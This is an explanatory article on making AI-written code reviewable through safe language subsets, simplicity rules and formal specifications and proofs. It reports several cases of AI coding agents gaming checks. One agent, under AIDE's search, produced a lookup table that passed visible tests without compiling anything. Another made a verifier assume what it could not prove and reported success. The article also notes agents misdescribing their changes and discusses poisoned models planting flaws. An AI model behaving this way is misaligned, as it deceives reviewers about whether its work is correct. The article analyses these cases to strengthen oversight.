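# Making AI-written code reviewable with simplicity rules and formal specifications

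## What reviewing AI-written code involves and what the rules try to do

In code review, a person or an AI model, usually not the author, reads a change to a program before it takes effect and decides whether the code may go into use. AI systems now write code faster than people can read it carefully, and some faults survive even careful reading. One response is to adopt reviewability rules, which limit the form of the code or require a document alongside it so that flaws are easier to find. A team might forbid the parts of a programming language that cause the most accidents, insist on the simplest program that does the job, or require a precise statement of what the program must do and a machine-checked proof that it does so. Each rule has a capability cost, meaning the tasks, speed, money or features that the team gives up by following it.

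### The path of a change

On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, developers review changes through pull requests. The author edits a copy of the code, saves ("commits") the edits, and asks the project to merge them into the main version. The reviewer sees the author's description of the change and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Automatic checks usually run first. Tests run the program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, while linters flag style violations and some common mistakes. The reviewer then reads the change, comments, asks for corrections, and approves or rejects it.

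Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that, besides catching faults, review spreads knowledge of the code through a team and gives a project control over what enters it. The older research they draw on treats the reviewer's attention as the scarce resource. That research found that the size of a change, the number of places it touches and how it is presented affect how hard it is to review and how many defects the reviewer finds. Rules that make changes smaller or plainer are therefore meant to make review easier and help reviewers find more defects.

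Suppose a shop wants a function (a named piece of a program that other parts can call) that pays refunds to customers and requires a manager's approval for any refund over 500 dollars. If the function is twenty lines long, a reviewer can check it against this requirement in a few minutes. The reviewer needs to check whether the code's comparison with 500 means "more than" or "at least", and whether the approval belongs to this refund or to an earlier one. If the same function arrives as 2,000 lines across a dozen files, with its own code for retries and currency conversion, the requirement is just as short, but reading the code takes days.

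### Why AI strains the process

The first strain on reviewers is the volume of AI-written code. AIDev, a research dataset of pull requests from coding agents (AI systems that write and submit changes largely on their own), contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, according to *Will It Survive?* (2026). In open-source AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, up from none in early 2024 using the same detection methods. The 17% is a minimum, because plenty of AI use leaves no trace. Developers who answered Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) estimated that 42% of the code they commit is AI-generated or AI-assisted.

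The increase in code would matter less if somebody understood each piece of it. When a person writes a function by hand, at least one person has thought it through, even if badly. In TechRadar's *'Whatever you try to fix breaks things even more'*, Gabriela Moreira, chief executive of the formal-specification company Quint, describes a "cognitive disconnection" between people and AI-written code. A programmer writing a refund function by hand may realise halfway through that nobody has considered refunds in a foreign currency. People are less likely to notice that gap when an AI writes the function.

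The person who submits the change may not know the surrounding code either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests came from developers with no prior ownership of the code, compared with 61.0% of human-only pull requests. Lack of ownership is therefore common without AI and modestly more common with it. Reading the pull request description can't safely replace understanding the code, because agents occasionally misdescribed their own changes in earlier work cited by *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

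The kinds of fault in AI-written code can also make it hard to review. In Sonar's survey, 61% of developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Reviewing AI-written code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's for 38%, and less for 27%. The 300 testers surveyed by DeviQA (2026), a software-testing company, most often reported logical errors (58%) and unhandled edge cases (52%) in AI-written code. Linters generally don't detect either. For example, a refund function might ask for approval above 5,000 dollars instead of 500, or skip the approval check whenever the customer pays by gift card. Both versions are well formed, so a reviewer will notice the error only with the requirement in mind.

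### How much goes in unread

The most widely quoted figures come from companies that sell remedies and need careful handling. Sonar, which sells code-review tools, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 about whether they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it. Of these, 48% "completely agreed" that they do, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% took neither side, and 14% disagreed. The headline of Sonar's press release (2026) said that only 48% verify AI output, and ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* went further, reporting that nearly half of developers don't check at all. The answers don't support ITPro's claim, because a developer who checks nine times out of ten could have picked "somewhat agree". The question also covers only the developer's own check before committing, and a colleague may still read the code afterwards.

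*81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) is a press release from TestMu AI, which sells testing tools. Among developers, the share was 93%. The figures cover "code or tests", and a single occasion is enough to count. The release gives no sample size and no baseline, which matters because programmers were merging code they half understood long before 2025. More usefully, it reports that 41% of teams run any automated check on AI-written code before merging it, and 55% rely on manual review. Among teams that use one AI model to score another's work, 29% regularly merge output they do not understand, compared with 15% of other teams. Using an AI judge may make people less careful, or teams with too much AI code to review may be more likely to use one.

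Academic studies of GitHub review records have produced results that are not fully consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61.38% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed 7,625 and humans alone 1,316. A missing record does not prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

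Agarwal and colleagues followed projects over time and found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written rate, about 14%, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

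*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives a more pessimistic picture, with human review becoming less common as signs of automation increase. Among the heaviest submitters, whom the study calls fleet operators, fewer than 30% of merged changes had a formal review by another human. But the gap between AI and non-AI changes disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. So a good deal of AI-written code is merged without an independent human reading it, but it is unclear whether the problem is growing. The case for reviewability rules depends instead on whether reviewers miss things even when they do review code, and there is older and better evidence that they do.

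### Accidental flaws and deliberate ones

A hidden flaw is a fault that the reviewer does not notice. The best-known accidental one is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" feature for checking that the other side was still there. One computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the other sent the message back. The code used the stated length without checking it against the real one. An attacker could therefore send a few bytes, state a length of about 64,000, and receive those bytes followed by whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

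OpenSSL added the faulty code on 31 December 2011 and disclosed the bug on 7 April 2014. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. The fix was a check that discards any request whose stated length exceeds the actual message. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the feature, said he had missed validating a variable that contained a length, and that the reviewer missed it too. The mistake was easy to miss because the flaw was an absent line, and a diff shows a reviewer only the lines that somebody added or removed.

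The writer of underhanded code intends it to look correct to a reviewer while it does something harmful. For some years programmers competed in public to write such code. The Underhanded C Contest (2015), named after the programming language C, asked for a function that a nuclear inspector could use to confirm that a warhead was real. The function had to compare a radiation scan with a reference pattern and return yes or no. It had to work properly in general but accept a fake under unusual conditions that the country under inspection could arrange. Entries earned extra points for being short and readable, and for having a bug that could pass for an honest mistake if found.

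Linus Åkesson of Sweden won with an entry that relied on a confusion between two formats for storing fractional numbers, which distorted the values in the comparison. Scott Craver, the contest's organiser, said that the code "looks completely innocent, simple, short and readable", in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. A contest gives the attacker an advantage, because there are weeks to polish one small function. But the judges also had an advantage over ordinary reviewers, because they knew that every entry contained a trick.

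*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Leonardo de Moura, argues that an adversary who poisons a model's training data, or compromises the service that delivers its output, could slip subtle weaknesses into everything the model writes, and could study a project's tests in order to get past them. The essay offers no case in which this has happened to an AI coding model, and de Moura has a stake in the remedy because he created Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs. The difference between accidental and deliberate flaws still matters for judging rules. Accidental flaws follow habits, so a rule aimed at the common habits will catch many of them, but flaws designed to exploit a gap in the rule are harder to catch.

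### Three kinds of rule

The oldest approach is to restrict programmers to a safe subset of a language, which forbids error-prone or hard-to-read features. A tool can usually enforce the ban without anyone reading the code. If OpenSSL's language had checked every read against the size of the data, the oversized heartbeat request would have produced an error instead of a leak, and reviewers could have stopped looking for that class of mistake. A language restriction would not catch the wrong limit in the refund function, because the language allows both 500 and 5,000.

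Simplest-solution rules instead try to reduce how much the reviewer has to keep track of. They cap the length or complexity of a change, or require the AI to submit the plainest program that meets the requirement. A wrong limit is easier to spot in twenty lines of code. But Åkesson's entry was also short and readable, so these qualities don't guarantee that a reviewer will find a flaw.

The most demanding rules ask for a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, written separately from the program. It usually has several parts:

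- A precondition is what must hold before a function runs. For refunds, it might be that the amount is greater than zero. Whoever calls the function has to make sure of it.
- A postcondition is what the function must guarantee afterwards: if it paid out more than 500 dollars, a manager had approved that refund.
- An invariant is a condition that must stay true throughout a program's run, or through every repetition of a loop. If the program works through a day's list of refunds one by one, the invariant could be that every payment over 500 dollars made so far has an approval on file.

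A proof here is a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets its specification for every permitted input. A verifier is a tool that checks by logic whether the code does so. In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI writes the proof in a special language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. De Moura puts a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit in full, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

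Tests take less effort and catch many errors, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. If the refund tests use 499, 500 and 501 dollars, code that handles those amounts correctly but pays out 9,000 dollars to anyone who asks will still pass. De Moura gives a real example, a C compiler built by Anthropic's AI agents that he says contained hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. A proof of the postcondition would cover every refund amount, including 9,000 dollars.

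The reviewer's work then moves from the code to the specification, which ought to be shorter. De Moura argues that a specification is also easier to write than an optimised program, and that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. The reviewer still has to read the specification carefully, because if it has 5,000 where the shop meant 500, a function with the same mistake will satisfy it and the kernel will accept the proof.

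## Which flaws a rule can exclude and which it leaves room for

Before choosing a rule, a team has to list the flaws it wants to keep out and say who or what might introduce them. A reviewer can't check "the code must be secure," but can check "no reading outside the data the program received" or "no refund over 500 dollars without a manager's approval." Those two requirements need different rules.

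### Drawing up the list

The usual starting point is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that can make software or hardware vulnerable to attack. The October 2026 edition has 956 active entries. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that defend software, sorts 694 of them into ten classes. The other 262 include 102 hardware design weaknesses and 115 code-quality problems, such as dead code, that don't by themselves let an attacker in.

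MITRE, which runs the catalogue, also publishes a top 25 list. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) draws on 39,080 vulnerability records. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*, cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's text to visitors' browsers and they run it as code, ranked first. SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, came second. Missing authorisation rose five places to fourth, and out-of-bounds writes, a memory flaw, came fifth.

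A general ranking of software vulnerabilities is a poor guide to which flaws matter most in a particular program. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) describes a team that looked for a ready-made list and found none that covered everything it cared about. Cross-site scripting didn't matter because the program isn't online. The team drew its own tree of flaws, in which the main concerns were memory errors and conflicts between parts of the program running at the same time. Its engineers also singled out parsers, the code that reads files and messages from outside. The refund shop would put missing approvals at the top of its list and might leave out memory errors if its language already prevents them.

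The source of a flaw matters as much as its kind. An AI model may make a mistake, it may have learned to produce whatever passes the checks, or somebody may have tampered with the model. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system in which AI agents write code and proofs that no human reads. Philipp requires the checks to hold even against an agent that acts like an adversary rewarded for a passing verdict, though without assuming that the agents intend harm. This default is sensible because code rarely reveals the motive behind a flaw. Philipp's own records of faulty work were not enough to distinguish honest error from gaming.

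### A model with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose a program could have 1,000 different flaws, and a reviewer would miss each one 5% of the time. If all 1,000 were present, the reviewer would miss 50 on average. Now suppose a rule makes 900 of them impossible and, by making the code plainer, halves the miss rate to 2.5%. The reviewer would miss an average of 2.5 of the remaining 100, a twentyfold improvement. A real program would contain only a few of the possible flaws by accident, perhaps one in a hundred, but that reduces both averages by the same factor, to 0.5 and 0.025.

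A writer who wants to plant a flaw needs only one that the reviewer would miss. If the reviewer's misses are independent of each other, the chance of catching all 100 flaws is 0.975^100, or about 8%. So there is a 92% chance that at least one would pass, and a writer able to search for it will find it. Without the rule the chance was practically 100%, so the rule barely reduces this writer's chance of success, even though it made accidents twenty times rarer.

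With N possible flaws and a miss rate of m, the expected number of flaws that pass is N × m, and a writer who searches for one that passes has a 1 − (1 − m)^N chance of finding it. To get that chance below 10%, the team has to reduce N × m to about 0.1. In the example, that means cutting the number of possible flaws from 100 to four, or the miss rate from one in forty to one in a thousand.

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, made a similar argument in the days of Windows 2000. His imaginary product has a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds 10,000, only 1% of the total, and so has probably not found the attacker's. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10%, an arithmetical slip that understates his case.)

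Anderson saw two promising solutions. One is a single fix that removes a whole class of bugs, such as a compiler that stops a common memory error. Safe subsets are an attempt at this. The other is to make the security-critical part so small that the defender can find every bug in it. Simplicity rules are an attempt at something similar. Anderson doubted that software vendors would accept a small critical part, because it would make applications harder to develop.

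### Where the model breaks

The weakest assumption is that the reviewer misses each flaw independently. If the reviewer missed everything on a bad day and nothing on a good one, the searching writer's chance of getting a flaw through would fall from 92% to 2.5%, although the average number of flaws that pass would stay at 2.5. Real reviewers are somewhere in between, since someone who doesn't understand currency conversion, for example, will tend to miss every flaw of that kind. If the 100 flaws came in ten kinds of ten, and the reviewer caught or missed each kind as a whole, the chance would be about 22%. These lower figures are less reassuring with an AI reviewer, because the same model may have the same blind spot in every change it reads.

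How much a second reviewer helps also depends on whether the reviewers' errors are independent. Two reviewers would cut the 92% to about 6% if their misses were unrelated, but would leave it at 92% if their misses were identical. Philipp ran reviews in separate sessions, without access to each other's output, but nearly all the agents used the same model, and he warns that this separation doesn't make their errors independent.

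The twentyfold gain against accidents assumes that the rule removes a representative sample of flaws. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses 2% of 900 easy flaws and 32% of 100 hard ones. The average miss rate is still 5%, and 50 flaws still pass. A rule that removes the easy flaws and halves the miss rate for the rest lets 16 through, a gain of only about threefold. Flaws that a tool can ban mechanically may well be ones that reviewers were already good at spotting, though Heartbleed was an exception.

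A rule can also introduce new flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) gives the example of Java, which removed the direct handling of memory addresses that causes many problems in C, but introduced flaws in how programs rebuild stored objects from untrusted data.

Finally, the 92% figure holds only if the writer can work out which flaw will pass. A writer who has to guess and gets one attempt succeeds 2.5% of the time, compared with 5% without the rule. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how much the writer can learn about the reviewer, and a writer can learn a lot from an automated check that returns a score after every attempt.

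### Searching without any intent to deceive

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents saw a written description and a set of tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combined those features but required nothing beyond the description. The gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests measured how far a program fitted the visible tests without doing what the description required.

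One task was to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a machine can run. A search program called AIDE had OpenAI's Codex agent write successive versions and built on whichever scored best on the visible tests. One early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex later wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that held the right answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. AIDE chose the lookup table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

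The task was to build a compiler, and the researchers report no instruction to deceive. Repeated attempts and a score were enough to produce a table of stored answers. Codex combined with AIDE was a searching writer in the model's sense, so the relevant distinction is between code that somebody wrote once and code that a process selected because it passed. A person who opened the file would have quickly recognised the table, but a rule that favoured the shorter program would have picked it, since it was 5,000 lines shorter than the genuine attempt.

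Such blatant cases were rare. More often, agents built features that worked on their own but not in combination. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that joined tables and grouped results didn't share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate. The worst gaps between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the fit was loose.

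More searching did not reliably close the gap, and more visible tests had mixed effects. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The right tests evidently help an agent that can do the work but lacks the feedback it needs, though they don't help much when the work is too hard for it.

### Which rules reach which flaws

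The entries below follow from how each rule works and from the cases that come after them. They are not measured rates.

| Flaw class | Safe subset | Simplest-solution rule | Specification and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: reading or writing outside the program's data | Excludes it if the language checks every access | Helps a little | Excludes it |
| Hidden control flow: code that runs where the text doesn't show it | Excludes the features that cause it | Leaves fewer paths to follow | Excludes wrong results, whatever path led to them |
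| Logic: a wrong formula, limit or order of steps | Doesn't reach most of it | Makes it easier to spot | Excludes what contradicts the specification |
| Authorisation: an action without the required permission | Doesn't reach it | Makes a missing check easier to spot | Excludes it if the specification says who may do what |
| Resource use: too much time, memory or money | Can forbid some causes, such as unlimited loops | Helps a little | Excludes it only if the specification sets a limit |
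| Timing: a secret that leaks through how long the program takes | Can forbid some causes | Helps a little | Needs a separate proof about timing |
| Missing requirement: something nobody wrote down | Doesn't reach it | Doesn't reach it | Doesn't reach it |

Language restrictions have been most successful against memory flaws. The safe part of Rust, a language designed as an alternative to C, rules out reading past the end of a block of data and using memory the program has already released. *Vulnerability Abundance* cites reports from Google and Microsoft that about 70% of their security vulnerabilities came from memory errors. Rust still allows logic errors and attacks that smuggle commands into a program's input. That explains how memory flaws can dominate at two companies with a lot of C and C++ while web flaws top MITRE's list. The same restriction could remove most of the security flaws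 in an old operating system but almost none in an online shop written in Python.

A language restriction can also exclude hidden control flow. In some languages, a programmer can redefine the plus sign so that what looks like ordinary addition runs a function from another file. An error can also make a program leave a function partway through, skipping lines the reviewer assumed would run. If the restriction bans both features, the reviewer can read the refund function from top to bottom and trust that it runs in that order.

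The best evidence on logic flaws comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), which describes an earlier project where AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a safe subset of the Ada language designed for proof. The verifier proved all 49,280 conditions. For most modules, these covered only run-time errors, such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads, not whether the code computed the right result.

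The proofs did not catch every defect. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two of the inputs used to derive the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the inputs. When Philipp's team tried the program against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the two computers appeared to connect properly, but the first encrypted message failed. In another module, an encoding routine was correct only for the smallest of the scheme's settings, and known-answer tests for the larger settings exposed the error.

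Authorisation flaws are logic flaws that harm a particular party, and ordinary tests can easily miss them. In Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It*, as in the earlier refund example, no test checks what happens when a large refund is attempted without a manager's approval. A specification that requires the approval would expose the flaw, but so would one more test, and the hard part of writing either is remembering the rule.

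Resource and timing flaws need their own requirements, because a program that returns the right answer can still take too long or leak a secret through its timing. Verifiers often prove that a program will finish, but that proof would still hold if a refund took a year. De Moura imagines an AI that rewrites an encryption library and leaves in a branch that depends on the secret key. He argues that a proof of constant-time behaviour would catch it at once. Such a proof has to describe the program at a level where timing is visible, and a proof that the library returns correct results would not catch the flaw. Philipp used measurement tools for timing instead, and counts the outcome as validated rather than proven.

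No rule on the form of code can enforce a requirement that nobody thought of. Zhao and colleagues examined the Anthropic C compiler that de Moura criticised for its hard-coded values. Claude wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, with a large standard test suite as the target. The compiler passed 97.8% of Zhao and colleagues' visible tests and 83.3% of their hidden ones. Nearly all the shortfall came from invalid programs that it compiled but should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs. On valid programs that combined features, the compiler passed more than 97% of the tests, which counts against de Moura's prediction that it would not generalise.

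### Whether a proof can be gamed

"A proof cannot be gamed," de Moura writes. "It covers all inputs by construction." This rules out the lookup table, because stored answers to a few dozen test programs can't satisfy a specification that covers every valid C program.

If the checker is sound, a proof reduces the model's miss rate to zero for any flaw that contradicts the specification, even for the searching writer, which better reading can't do. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that errors in AI-written proofs can waste time and resources but can't lead a working checker to accept a false proof. When Philipp tried a set of deliberately false proofs on his verified checkers, the checkers rejected every one.

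But a proof that covers all inputs doesn't necessarily cover all properties. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verified software, describes the guarantee more exactly as ruling out "every class of bug the specification captures". A refund function could meet its postcondition about approvals for every possible amount and still send customers' details to the wrong place, because the postcondition doesn't mention those details. If a specification covers 80 of the 100 flaws left in the model, the other 20 still give a searching writer a chance of about 40%.

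There is good evidence that when AI-written code must pass a verifier, flaws shift to whatever the proof leaves open. In Philipp's SPARK project, an agent that couldn't prove some conditions made the verifier assume them and reported success, until a human reviewer noticed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training models with a verifier's verdict as the reward, found "specification hacking", in which code satisfies a specification too weak to require the intended program, and had to replace its training problems with a harder, filtered set. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) found verifier-approved programs with no postcondition.

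The tools and procedures around the checker face the same pressure. Philipp planted defects to test his whole system and found six gaps, all in the parts meant to protect the specifications and enforce the process. He closed them, but he concludes that the approach "moves trust; it does not remove it". Ye and colleagues likewise had to specify which parts of a project an agent may edit and which assumptions a proof may use. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) goes further and lets an audit of the submitted code overrule the verifier.

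*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as the model being trained becomes more capable. None of the four kinds of reward it studied was a proof, so the result bears only indirectly on de Moura's claim. A sound proof checker remains effective as models improve, because a false statement has no valid proof. However, a more capable model is more likely to find a gap in the specification.

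A wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof when the proof persuades a reviewer to skip a check that would have caught the flaw, such as the trial against OpenSSH. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes the claim without this condition. That is too strong as a general rule, because the SPARK proofs excluded memory errors even in the module with the swapped items.

De Moura's claim holds in a narrower form. A writer can't game a proof of a fixed specification if the checker and the rest of the trusted base are sound and the writer can't alter them. That is still a large gain, because a reviewer can read a short specification several times. The gain is smaller if the same AI writes both the code and the specification, since the same misunderstanding can then appear in both.

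## Choosing the language and banning features

A language restriction works even without a specification, because the compiler enforces it on every program, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Matching the language to the list of flaws

The best choice depends on which flaws the team wants to exclude. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran an automated bug-finder called NOVA over 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), the findings in C and C++ clustered in memory errors and those in JavaScript in injection attacks. In PHP, Java and Python, the main problem was broken access control (authorisation flaws). Unit 42 hasn't named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the counts, but the pattern fits the earlier figures from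 Google, Microsoft and MITRE. Moving the online shop to Rust would gain it little because Python already checks memory access.

Hardware and existing code also limit the choice of language. A device driver needs direct control of the hardware, which few languages offer. SoylentNews reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wants Rust for new kernel code but generally opposes rewriting existing C code. AI models also write some restricted languages less well than popular ones, so choosing one of those languages further reduces what the models can do.

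A tool should enforce whatever the team chooses. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) rates code review and written guidelines as low-effort but variable, tests as reliable only for the paths they exercise, and type systems and linters as more dependable than either. A compiler enforces rules most firmly, because code that breaks them doesn't compile. A linter does nearly as well if a failed check blocks the merge and the author of the change can't edit the linter's settings. An AI agent with access to those settings might loosen them, much as the agent in Philipp's SPARK project made the verifier assume what it couldn't prove.

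### How memory safety and strict types work

In C, the programmer must keep every read and write inside the right block of memory. Rust enforces this in two ways. When a program accesses a list item by its position, the compiled code checks the position against the list's length. If the position is too large, the program stops in a controlled way, known as a panic. The compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of data and which parts have borrowed access to it. It rejects any program in which borrowed access could outlast the data, so code that tries to read released memory fails to compile instead of creating a security hole.

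Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes how the company Runtime Verification rewrote a Linux routine in safe Rust with help from AI models. The C routine, which reads descriptions of video formats from USB cameras, had two memory vulnerabilities, sixteen years apart. It first counts the items in the description to decide how much memory to reserve, then goes through the description again to store them. When the team restored an old mismatch between the counting and the storing, the C version wrote past the end of the memory it had reserved, while the Rust version panicked on the same input.

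A different fault remained after the translation. Both versions calculated the size of a video frame as bits per pixel × width × height ÷ 8, in a number format that holds only 32 binary digits. If a camera reports 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels, the product is exactly 2^32, which wraps round to zero. The driver then records a frame of half a gigabyte as zero bytes. Memory safety doesn't prevent this, because zero is a valid number and the program never reads or writes in the wrong place.

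Strict types can exclude some errors of meaning as well. A type states what kind of value a variable may hold, and the compiler rejects code that mixes types up. Khachaturov's example is the state of a network connection, which a programmer could store in either of these ways:

```
// Allows four combinations, one of them nonsense
struct Connection { bool isConnected; bool isConnecting; }

// Allows exactly three states
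enum Connection { Disconnected, Connecting, Connected }
```

A program that uses two yes-or-no values can record a connection as both connected and still connecting, which the three-way type makes impossible. Khachaturov's further claim that the type limits an AI to valid transitions is too strong, because the compiler would still accept code that jumps straight from disconnected to connected.

Types can also enforce some steps that reviewers would otherwise have to check. Operating systems use locks to stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and forgetting to take or release a lock is a common mistake in C. Kroah-Hartman, an experienced kernel maintainer, explained that in the kernel's Rust code a programmer can reach the protected data only by taking the lock, and the compiler arranges its release. He estimated in a conference talk that Rust's checks would remove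 60% of kernel bugs.

### Ten rules for C

Teams that have to keep writing C can ban its riskiest features. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds spacecraft, wrote a well-known short list of rules for safety-critical code, *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006). He complained that most coding guidelines had well over 100 rules, rarely let tools check code thoroughly and had little effect on what programmers did. He limited himself to ten rules, each specific enough to check mechanically.

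| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Use simple control flow, with no `goto` jumps and no function that calls itself, directly or through others | A tool can then work out how much memory the calls need and show that they end |
| 2. Give every loop a fixed upper limit that a tool can confirm | Prevents runaway code |
| 3. Reserve no new memory after start-up | Memory allocation can be unpredictable, and programmers forget to release memory or use it after releasing it |
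| 4. Keep each function to about 60 lines, or one printed page | A reader can understand and check it as a unit |
| 5. Average at least two assertions per function (checks for conditions that should never occur) | More assertions catch more defects |
| 6. Declare each variable in the smallest possible part of the program | Code elsewhere can't corrupt it, and fewer lines could have set a wrong value |
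| 7. Check the result of every function call and the validity of every input to a function | Otherwise an error can go unnoticed by the code that needs to handle it |
| 8. Limit the preprocessor, which rewrites the text of a C program before compilation | It can hide what the code does, and ten on/off options can produce 1,024 versions to test |
| 9. Use at most one level of pointer (a variable that holds a memory address), and no pointers to functions | Pointers make data hard to follow, and function pointers can stop a tool from proving that no function calls itself |
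| 10. Compile with every warning on, run a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it) every day, and allow no warnings | Programmers often dismiss warnings that turn out to be right |

Several of these rules help the reviewer only indirectly. They ban code that a tool can't analyse, so that the tool can establish facts such as "every loop ends" and the reviewer doesn't have to. Rule 10 goes furthest by requiring programmers to rewrite even code that triggers a false alarm, until the analyser stops reporting it.

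A programmer or an AI could fill Rule 5's quota with assertions that check nothing, such as "1 equals 1". To prevent this, Holzmann treats an assertion as a violation if a tool can prove that it will never fail.

Tools that enforce the rules automatically are now easy to buy. SciTools' *The Power of Ten* describes an analyser that can check rules such as loop limits and function length on every change. Evidence that the rules work is more limited. Holzmann reported encouraging results from experimental use at JPL but gave no figures. Tools also have trouble judging whether a check in the code is the right one. Rule 7 comes closest to addressing the mistake behind Heartbleed, where the code trusted a length supplied from outside. But a programmer could satisfy an analyser by comparing that length with the wrong limit.

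### MISRA C and SPARK

A British motor-industry group first published MISRA C in 1998. It has well over 100 rules and covers far more of the language than Holzmann's list, and JPL's own C standard cites both. A team must obey some MISRA C rules without exception, may break others if it records the reason, and can treat the rest as advice. A tool can check many of the rules with certainty, such as a ban on a particular keyword. For others, such as the ban on reading a variable before giving it a value, no tool can give the right answer for every program, so an analyser will miss some violations or raise false alarms.

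SPARK starts from Ada, which was already stricter than C, and removes features that would prevent a verifier from reasoning about the program. For example, evaluating an expression may not change any data. Two names may not refer to the same data if the code changes it through one of them, so a reader who sees a change to `total` knows that `limit` is still the same. Programmers can write preconditions and postconditions in the code.

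A clean MISRA C report means that the analyser found none of the forbidden patterns. If the verifier is sound, a successful SPARK proof means that the program can't read outside its data or divide by zero, and that it meets whatever postconditions its authors wrote. Holzmann wants assertions that might fail when the program runs, whereas SPARK's verifier has to prove that each one never will.

SPARK's stronger guarantee takes more upkeep. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-copying code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The latest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof, although the code was still correct. Ochem expected the repair to take several days, but an AI agent finished it in about an hour. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops SPARK, and this was a single repair to code he already knew was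 correct. A team using MISRA C may also get new warnings when it updates its analyser, but it has no proofs to repair.

### What Android's figures show

Google has published the best field evidence on switching languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. In 2025, memory errors fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

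One case is too few to estimate a precise rate, but chance can't explain a gap this large. At the C and C++ rate, 5 million lines of Rust would contain about 5,000 memory vulnerabilities. A more serious concern is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Even if Google had found only one in a hundred of them, the density would still be fifty times lower than in C and C++. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors before anyone reviews the code. There is therefore a strong case that Rust itself caused most of the reduction.

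Vander Stoep also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. After merging medium and large changes, developers rolled back the Rust ones about a quarter as often as the C++ ones.

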